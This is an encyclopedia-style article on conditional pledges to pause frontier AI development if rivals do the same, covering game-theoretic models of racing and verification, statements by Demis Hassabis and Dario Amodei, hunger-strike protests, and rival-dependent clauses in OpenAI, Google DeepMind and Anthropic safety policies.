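# Pledges to pause AI development if rivals do the same

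## What a conditional pause pledge is and the problem it answers

A conditional pause pledge is a promise to stop or slow artificial intelligence (AI) development only if named rivals do the same. Heads of AI companies, researchers, campaigners and drafters of treaties have made or proposed such promises. For example, Anthropic, the US company that builds the Claude models, said in June 2026 that it would slow down if other developers verifiably did so. Governments had already made similar promises on other issues. They have tied halts in nuclear testing to each other's conduct, and some have offered deeper cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if others cut too.

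In a unilateral pause, one party stops regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic took a limited step of this kind on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the start of training for the company's next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In a mutual pause, all the parties that matter stop under the same terms. A conditional pledge is a promise to join a mutual pause, and the company or government that makes it keeps building until the condition is met.

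A pause usually stops frontier training runs, the computations that produce models at or near the most capable level. The first stage of a run, pretraining, is the longest and most expensive, and it gives the model its basic abilities by training it on a very large dataset. Developers also use the same chips to answer customers' requests and run safety experiments, and neither has to stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two leading AI countries in which both halt research into stronger models but continue safety research.

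A developer that pauses alone keeps its existing models but falls further behind every month as rivals train better ones. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 accepting that no lab can slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure". Governments face a worse version of this problem. In a hypothetical example from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligent system if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, with results just as bad for Americans. A government that puts its own survival first would then build. A credible Chinese promise to stop would lower the 20 per cent, and once that figure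 fell below 10, the same government would do better to hold back.

### What the promise has to contain

A company that says "we stop if they stop" must halt when its rival halts or break its word. "We continue unless they stop" sounds similar but commits the company to nothing. It describes what will happen while the rival keeps going and leaves open what will happen afterwards, so a company that never pauses can never break it. Listeners tend to assume it also promises a pause, much as a child who hears "no pudding unless you eat your greens" expects pudding after eating them. A full pledge says both that the company will continue while its rival does and that it will stop if its rival stops. A company that says only that it will continue unless its rival stops, and whose rival is unlikely to stop, has a lasting excuse to go on.

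Even a full pledge means little until its maker specifies five things, including the trigger, the evidence and the promised action. Take "we will stop if China stops". The trigger is vague, because the Chinese government might halt its own projects while private labs in Hangzhou carry on. The evidence is whatever would convince the speaker that the halt is real, and gathering it is the work of verification. The promised action is also unclear, because "stop" could cover every training run or only the largest ones, and people who agree on the danger still disagree about this. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, records that they could not settle what they meant by "pause". They came closest to agreeing on a government ban on frontier models, for example those trained with more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4, with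 smaller models left alone.

The pledge needs to specify what ends the pause, which may be a date, an event or a finding that it is safe to continue. Finally, someone has to judge whether the pledge's condition is met and when it stops being met. If the pledger is the judge, it can always find some way in which the rival's halt is incomplete.

### Why each side races

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide once whether to pause or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each developer, with higher numbers better. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

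| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race, and a higher number means a better outcome. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the research organisation RAND in 1950, and its name comes from a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other.

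An unconditional promise to pause doesn't help A here, because B would race and collect 4. But if A's promise is conditional and B is sure that A will pause exactly when B pauses, B can only choose between 3 for pausing and 1 for racing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes the general point that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma and an unconditional one is not. It adds that conditional commitments are much harder for a party acting alone to construct, probably because the party has to bind itself to more complicated behaviour.

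### Two pledges that wait for each other

If companies A and B both promise "I pause only if you do", each breaks its word only by pausing while the other races. Both keep their pledges if they both pause or both race. Two companies that made the promise sincerely can therefore race for years without either having lied, each pointing to the other's training runs as proof that its condition has not been met.

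Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, describe the same puzzle with two people who each say "I go on vacation if you go" and "I don't go on vacation if you don't go". These statements are consistent with both going and with both staying home. The paper counts such a pair of strategies as an agreement if one of the possible outcomes is at least as good for everyone as the others. Under that rule the two pause pledges would lead to both developers pausing, since 3 each is better than 1 each. The paper also proves that players who can condition on each other's moves can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But the proof requires the players to hand their strategies to a computer or a trusted third party, which works out a result that nobody can then depart from, and AI developers have no such referee.

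They can get out of the loop in a few ways. One side can stop first and trust the other to follow, at the risk of ending with 0. Both can sign a single text with a single starting date, which turns two conditional promises into one joint commitment. Or they can use an assurance contract, a pledge that binds its signers only once a set number have signed.

### What detection changes

A common starting date gets both sides to stop, but A could still restart in secret and hope for the 4. Suppose B catches a cheat with probability *p* and then resumes its own programme, so that both are racing and A gets 1. With probability 1 − *p* nobody notices and A gets 4. Keeping the agreement pays A at least as well as cheating when

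3 ≥ 4(1 − *p*) + *p*

The right-hand side is 4 − 3*p*, so the condition holds when *p* is at least one third.

That is a surprisingly low bar, and Gan gets almost the same result from a more detailed model. His two countries get 2.5 each from a joint pause, 3.2 from a breakout that goes unanswered, 1.0 from a race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. With these payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection cancels the gain from cheating. He chose the payoffs for illustration and offers no evidence for them, and the required chance of detection depends on them. If the lone racer in the table above could win 9 instead of 4, it would rise from a third to three quarters. People who think the first superintelligence will decide everything will therefore demand much stricter inspection than people who expect a modest head start, even if they agree about everything else.

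The threshold also assumes that B learns of the breach while there is still time to respond, and that B would carry out its threat to resume (here it would, since it gets 1 from racing and 0 from waiting). The threshold is set to make cheating unattractive to a rival who weighs the expected payoffs, and at exactly one third, an attempt to cheat still succeeds two times in three. A government that will accept no more than a one in ten chance of an unnoticed breakout needs 90 per cent detection. Gan also finds that racing remains a stable outcome even with inspectors, because a side that expects the other to cheat does best to cheat as well.

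The same arithmetic applies to repeated play. Suppose A and B choose repeatedly, each responds to a breach by racing permanently, and *p* is the chance of another round. Pausing is again worthwhile when *p* is at least one third. But Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, note that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought on most tasks, arrives once and ends the game. The closer AGI seems, the less a threat about later rounds deters a breach. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and lists repeated play among the factors that intensify competition between the United States and China.

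### When neither side wants to cheat

The single choice changes if the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because the lone racer is likelier to lose control of what it builds. A now prefers to pause if B pauses, since 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to race if B races, since 1 is more than 0. Joint pausing and joint racing are both stable, and neither side wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word. This is an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In it, "I will pause if you pause" describes what each side would do anyway.

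Each side must still be confident enough that the other will pause. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so A pauses when *q* is at least one half. If a joint race is worth 0.5 to each side instead of 1, the required confidence falls to one third. Katzke and Futerman rely on this effect when they argue that verification of a superintelligence ban could be far from perfect and still work. Inspection is easier here than in the prisoner's dilemma because it only has to reassure people who already want to comply.

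Abraham and colleagues give a formula for whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, which depends on how large the prize looks relative to the danger. In their model, two countries each choose between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects risk, and neither option is a full halt. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and *x* is the chance that a careful country still wins against a hasty one. If either hurries, both bear a cost *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and an assurance game when it is smaller. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the dividing line is a cost of 2.4. A prisoner's dilemma can become an assurance game without a treaty that changes the payoffs, if both governments come to believe that *c* is large enough and each knows that the other believes it.

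The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also considers the gap between the competitors. If both sides fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If neither fears it enough, both race, especially when they are nearly level. There are two cases in between: the assurance game, and one where the front-runner would rather pause and the laggard would rather race. Matching pledges do the most good in the assurance game. In the other case, the laggard's pledge would do little good without inspectors and a penalty for breaking it.

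Worse, both sides may prefer racing together to pausing together. In each round of the experimental game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players get 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Joint safety gives players a higher total over the whole game only if the risk they build up through unsafe development can exceed about 13 per cent. A government that thinks the danger is below its own equivalent threshold has no reason to want a mutual pause, so a rival's offer to stop will not persuade it.

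### Mutual and unilateral pauses in debate

Public debate often doesn't reach these questions, because one person proposes a mutual pause and the other argues against a unilateral one. Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) shows this in a short comic dialogue. A supporter suggests that the United States negotiate a pause with China that both sides could monitor and enforce, and the opponent answers that America cannot stop alone. The supporter guesses that the real objection may be that China would refuse, or sign and then cheat, or that the world would lose the benefits of AI or the chatbots it already has. The supporter answers each of these objections, but the opponent ignores the answers and keeps arguing against stopping alone.

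The supporter's plan covers most of what a pledge needs. An agreed red line would start the pause, each country would monitor the other's data centres, training of new models would stop while existing ones kept running, and agreed green lines would end the pause. The plan is least specific about who would judge, with both governments and the scientific community having "input".

Alexander sides with the supporter and caricatures the opponent, so his dialogue doesn't show how common the mistake is, but people do make it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

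A fairer version of the opponent's argument is that if one side secretly breaks a mutual pause, the pause becomes unilateral in practice and leaves the honest side with the 0. Alexander's supporter agrees that this worry, which is about the size of *p*, is worth debating.

Alexander also claims that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause", and he quotes the campaign group PauseAI and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both call for an international halt. He is probably right about a complete stop, but slowing down is different. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese labs learn so much from American ones that a US slowdown would shrink the American lead less than people fear, and that Washington could regulate without a deal. If so, 0 is too low a payoff for a front-runner that slows down alone. If the true payoff is above the 1 it gets from a joint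 race, the front-runner does better to slow down even when its rival races, so it doesn't need to make its slowdown conditional.

David Krueger, the keynote speaker at recent protests for a pause, wants the pledge to stay conditional at every stage. In the sequence Alexander quotes, company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and an international pause follows.

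## Lab leaders who said they would pause if everyone did

Krueger's sequence begins with company leaders agreeing to a conditional pause. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, came close to that in January 2026. During the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in, and he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

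A spoken answer like this is a weak pledge, because Hassabis signed nothing, named no date and would face no penalty for changing his mind. He also said that a pause would need "international collaboration". According to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of the 26-minute conversation, he wanted an international institution to take the final steps towards AGI. It would be modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European states runs jointly. He conceded that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Without it, he would fall back on cooperation between the heads of the leading labs, nearly all of whom he said he got on with.

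His answer was warmer than his response to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which he refused to sign. He told Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, came out in 2026, that only the signatories would have stopped, when the whole world had to, including China, and that nobody had settled who would monitor it. He also thought a pause could make things worse. Chips and data centres would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, so by the end a clever teenager in a garage might own as much computing power as a data centre has today. The race would then resume with far more competitors. For now, he said, there were only a few leading developers "and we all know each other".

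Chang asked about a pause that everyone joined, which removes the first objection but not the second, because chips would still improve during it. Hassabis may have changed his mind about the hardware, or he may have been imagining a pause that ends differently. The CERN idea suggests the latter, since labs that had moved their most advanced work into a shared institution would have no separate race to restart.

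### Amodei's preference for a slower pace

Hassabis also appeared at Davos with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in a session chaired by Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, which was made with speech-recognition software, Amodei thought AI might surpass humans at everything within one or two years, or a little longer, while Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten. Hassabis said a "slightly slower pace" than even his own forecast might be good, so that society could get the change right, but that this would take some coordination. Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's timelines.

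When Amodei later asked why the industry couldn't slow to Hassabis's timeline, Beddoes told him that he could slow down. He said he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow. He proposed that the United States stop selling advanced chips to China. He said the competition would then be only "between me and Demis", and he was "very confident" that they could work it out.

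Amodei's plan needs no Chinese promise and no inspectors in Chinese data centres, because it relies on China being unable to keep up. But it depends on the US government withholding chips from China, and the government had decided to sell them. An embargo would also take time to work, and Hassabis told Chang that Chinese companies were perhaps six months behind. American labs that slowed by more than that would be relying on the embargo to hold China back before their lead ran out.

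"Me and Demis" was presumably shorthand for the American labs, but it leaves out OpenAI, xAI and Meta. Those companies would compete with Anthropic even if China dropped out, and they could win over its customers, investors and best researchers while it held back, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out. "Can't" wasn't quite right either, since Amodei managed a six-week delay ten months later.

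Hassabis had shown the same preference before the meeting, in an interview for Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. Shortages of components such as high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips need, were slowing the field, and he said "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". A slowdown caused by a field-wide shortage is easy for a competitor to welcome because no lab has to go first.

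### What the protesters had asked for

Chang's question closely resembled a demand that a hunger striker had put to Hassabis four months earlier. The hunger strikes began in San Francisco on 1 September 2025, when the activist Guido Reichstadter sat down outside Anthropic's office, taking only electrolytes and vitamins. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and repair the harm already done, and he asked to meet Amodei. His demand did not depend on what other companies did. SF Standard (2025) reported two weeks into the strike that Anthropic had not replied publicly.

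Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office on 5 September in support. At first he asked the company's staff to do everything in their power to stop the race. Within days he had narrowed this to an open letter asking Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. Trazzi told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, that he chose this request because he wanted something that would improve the world and that Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks". He complained that many people had misread it as a call to stop at once. He meant the statement as a first step towards a coordinated halt, ideally under an international agreement.

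Trazzi wrote that a close colleague had passed the letter to Hassabis. Hassabis gave the answer Trazzi wanted in January, in reply to a journalist. The strike may have helped draw attention to the question, but Hassabis did not link his answer to it in his remarks, and he had been thinking about a worldwide pause since at least 2023. Trazzi (2026) says in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* that DeepMind employees supported the protest internally, but this is his own account.

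He then took the demand to the other labs. On 21 March 2026 dozens of people gathered outside Anthropic and went on to OpenAI and xAI, according to a local television report, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026). They wanted every major lab's chief executive to commit publicly to a conditional pause. The organisers, Stop The AI Race (2026), wrote that "Demis has taken the first step" and that it was now the turn of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei.

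Stop The AI Race announced a second march for 27 June. It again cited Hassabis's answer, and claimed that Amodei had said he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. That is close to Amodei's words in the Forum's transcript, but he was expressing confidence about a hypothetical and did not promise to pause. The organisers put their question to Hassabis as well as to Amodei and Altman, so even they did not treat his "I think so" as the public commitment they had asked for.

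### How much of a pledge this amounts to

A full pledge specifies a trigger, the evidence for it, the promised action, what ends the pause and who judges whether its terms are met. The table shows how fully Trazzi's demand and the two leaders' remarks specify three of these.

| | Trazzi's demand | Hassabis's answer | Amodei's remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | All other major AI companies in the West and China halt | Every company and country joins | China slows too, or loses access to American chips |
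| Evidence | None named at first; the March 2026 organisers added independent auditors | None named | An enforceable agreement, which he thinks very hard to get |
| Promised action | Halt frontier development | Advocate a pause | Slow to Hassabis's timeline |

None of them says who would judge or what would end the pause. The lack of an end condition matters most for Hassabis, since his 2023 complaint about a moratorium concerned what would happen when it finished.

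Hassabis also promised less than Trazzi had demanded. If Transformer reported the question correctly, he agreed to advocate a pause, which he could do while his company kept training models. Trazzi had asked him to speak for DeepMind, but Hassabis ran one division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Alphabet's chief executive and board could overrule him.

Amodei discussed evidence only to explain why he didn't expect an agreement. On the same stage, he compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Inspections must be better when there is more to gain by cheating, so someone who sees the stakes that way may well call an agreement unenforceable even if others would accept it.

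### "Every company and country"

Each extra party that has to agree makes the condition harder to meet. If ten parties must join a pause and each is 90 per cent likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance that all ten join is about 35 per cent. With twenty parties it falls to 12 per cent. The true odds could be better, because governments and companies watch one another and a joint American and Chinese decision would probably bring many others along. But if every party really must join, a single holdout can still block the pause.

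In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim discussed the two lab leaders' remarks alongside a speech that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, gave at the same meeting. Carney warned that the institutions countries use to solve problems together were under threat. Hashim concluded that the executives were asking for outside help just as the governments that might have provided it were becoming less able to cooperate.

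Requiring everyone to pause can become a standing excuse to keep building. Hassabis may be entirely sincere, because he had already said in 2023 that a pause was no use unless the whole world took part. But his remarks to Mallaby can support a narrower condition. If only a few developers are at the frontier and they all know each other, a pause among those few would cover most of the danger today, and Trazzi's list of major companies in the West and China roughly matches that group. Hassabis also expected cheaper computing to bring in more developers over time. If he is right, a universal pause will need more participants each year.

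### What a public answer can still change

Rivals would learn little from the words alone, as the assurance game shows. In that game, racing alone yields 2 and joint racing yields 1. If A promises to pause but secretly means to race, it gains when B believes the promise, because it gets 2 instead of 1. An honest A and a dishonest A would therefore say the same thing. B would learn something from the promise only if breaking it would lower A's payoff by more than the 1 that A gains by lying. In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone yields 4, the penalty would have to be more than 3.

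Employees could resign over a broken promise, or journalists and politicians could quote it back to the leader who made it. Political scientists call such penalties for going back on a public commitment audience costs. Critics can impose them only if they can show that the leader broke his word. Hassabis's promise applies only if everyone pauses, so nobody can show that he has broken it while any other company or country is still building.

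Some leaders may think the danger so small that they would rather everyone raced than everyone paused. Such a leader has a reason to say he wouldn't pause even if everyone else did, since saying he would might help bring about a pause he doesn't want. Hassabis said he would, which is slight evidence that he isn't one of these leaders and gave other labs slightly more reason to think a deal was possible.

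He also gave campaigners a precedent. Before January they were asking whether any lab head would accept a conditional pause, and in March they could ask three others to match him. The effect on the labs is less clear, since the June marchers were still asking the same question. At a later march Trazzi instead asked San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. A city-wide ban would apply whether or not DeepMind in London or any lab in China paused, so it would be a unilateral pause, though imposed on several companies at once.

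Hassabis supplied some of the missing details in July 2026, when he proposed an American standards body to which developers would submit new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the frontier labs could coordinate a "slowdown", Semafor reported. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, explains that he based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry polices its own brokers. Altman was among the rivals who praised the plan, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

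Under the plan, a US body would judge when a slowdown is needed, and a dangerous test result could trigger one. In January, Hassabis's condition had been that every rival join. The body would call on all American labs together, so they might not have to wait for each other. But it has no authority over Chinese developers, so the plan doesn't solve the problem that Amodei gave as his reason for not slowing down.

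Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported that by September Hassabis was calling the direction of Amodei's essay on pacing AI development "correct". In October he told a summit in Dublin that some kind of international standards body would eventually be needed. The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026) described him by then as DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Unlike a contract, a statement in an interview does not bind a lab's next chief executive.

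## Safety policies that loosen when rivals race ahead

Some labs have made written promises about their rivals, which commit a company more firmly than an interview answer does. The earliest is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

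The other project does not have to promise anything in return. OpenAI would give way because a careful rival was about to succeed, so the promise is more generous than a conditional pause pledge. It is also fairly specific, with a rough probability and a time limit. But OpenAI would decide for itself which projects shared its values and how close they were to succeeding. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

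OpenAI does not appear ever to have invoked the clause. In 2026 it was still competing with every other frontier developer, and an agreement to assist one of them would have been hard to hide. Anthropic had arguably come near the trigger, going by Amodei's forecast at Davos of roughly one or two years. To act on that, OpenAI would have had to believe him, accept that Anthropic shared its values and conclude that Anthropic would get there first. It would not conclude that if it expected to win the race itself.

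Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's newer principles drop the promise to step aside. That month Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring, which is hard to reconcile with helping a single project finish first. The Charter, including the promise to step aside, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

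### OpenAI's rule for careless rivals

Under the Charter, OpenAI would hold back if a rival was careful. In April 2025 the company added a rule for careless rivals to its Preparedness Framework, the policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they need. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

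Unlike a developer that pledges a conditional pause, a company with a loosening clause like this one starts with limits and keeps them until a rival drops its own. The clause might deter carelessness, much as the threat to resume racing deters cheating on a pause, because a lab gains less by cutting corners if it expects others to follow. But this works only if the lab cares how others respond, and a developer that never had a safety policy is unlikely to change its plans because OpenAI might relax a filter.

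OpenAI set four conditions for loosening its safety policy. It would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of these, since outsiders can't challenge a change they don't know about. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because it is easiest to meet when the danger is already high. If a rival's model already helps anyone make a weapon, a second such model adds little risk.

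OpenAI also judges whether it has met the conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects internal recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In a separate document published in 2026 to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

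### Google DeepMind's wording

Google DeepMind shares the reasoning but is vaguer about what follows from it. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company calls the safety of frontier models a "global public good" and writes that some of its mitigations would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It also used to warn that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it had dropped that warning from the passage by version 3.0, in September 2025.

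The argument behind the clause remains. When Google DeepMind (2025) updated the framework in February 2025, it described the security of advanced models as "a collective-action problem", in which one developer's precautions are worth much less if others don't take them. That is a reason to persuade other labs to take precautions, but it could equally serve as a reason to relax one's own. A company that can rewrite its framework whenever it likes can relax its precautions without such a clause.

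Outsiders might not notice quickly if Google DeepMind loosened its safety framework. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company issued the April 2026 version without a press release, though every earlier version had one. The article considers the update an improvement overall, but says the framework still relies on internal judgement with "limited external accountability".

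### Anthropic's earlier promise to pause

Anthropic had made a firmer promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

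By May 2025 the rule was more precise. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covered the case in which a model needed the stricter safeguards known as AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, and the company could not put them in place at once. Anthropic would then monitor the capabilities of any newer model during pretraining. If they matched or exceeded those of the first model, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The rule did not depend on what competitors did, and Anthropic also promised to prepare its staff for such pauses.

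A footnote about changing Anthropic's safety policy covered the case where another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

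So Anthropic already had a loosening clause while it was promising to pause. The clause was looser than OpenAI's in one respect, because Anthropic could have acted on a forecast that a rival was about to build a dangerous system, while OpenAI's applies after a rival releases one.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from a stricter list of recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, for example, the industry recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. At the same level, Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its AI development,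 systematically test its models' behaviour and publish risk reports. The company says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew its promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

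Anthropic's policy still includes some promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. They cover only "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under the first promise, if Anthropic has built such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

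A pause therefore uses up the lead that justifies it. The policy does not specify how long a "significant" lead is, but suppose Anthropic counts only a lead of more than four months. Suppose also that it is eight months ahead and stops completely while its rivals continue at their usual speed. It loses a month of lead for every month it waits, so the promise lapses after four months whether or not the safeguards are ready. With a lead of four months or less, the promise would never take effect.

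The second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can. This comes close to a conditional pause pledge, since Anthropic commits to being careful if everyone else is. But one careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

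If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. The appendix contains no promise to delay in the remaining case, where several labs are close together and at least one is careless, which is when the fear of falling behind is strongest.

The rewrite also changed the default for when it is unclear what rivals are doing. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would pause unless it decided that a rival's conduct justified lower safeguards, whereas under version 3.0 it will continue unless it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are safe. Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell which scenario applies, so the new default could matter more than what the policy says about each scenario.

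Anthropic's policy still limits its use of rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on the argument that its own models add little to that risk, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and report what it has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission, as well as from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

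Later versions did not change the scenarios. Version 3.1, in April 2026, added that they "do not preclude us from taking cautionary action" and that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic (2026) presented this as a clarification, since the company had already been free to pause. Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down if others verifiably did went beyond anything in the appendix. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic used its freedom to pause and postponed training its next flagship model, UA.News reported.

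Anthropic has also redefined which models count as highly capable. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, explains that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI tools sped up research enormously but other obstacles slowed it by as much, overall progress would look normal, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed and its promises to delay would not apply.

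### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a RAND report that judged security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers to be "currently not possible". The company said it could have formally kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

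The evidence for ambiguity is good. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was one of its thresholds. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause if Anthropic could make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, because it already had the ASL-3 security that was also required. This weakens the sceptical reading of the timing, that Anthropic moved the threshold as it got close to it.

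GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, describes another justification for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would bring expensive safeguards or even a pause. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to the new policy. Anthropic now has a duty to delay if it has a significant lead, which gives it a reason to doubt that it is that far ahead.

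The fear of falling behind drew the most attention. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. He still preferred that Anthropic break its commitments openly, which he wrote showed more integrity than breaking them silently later, perhaps just before a release.

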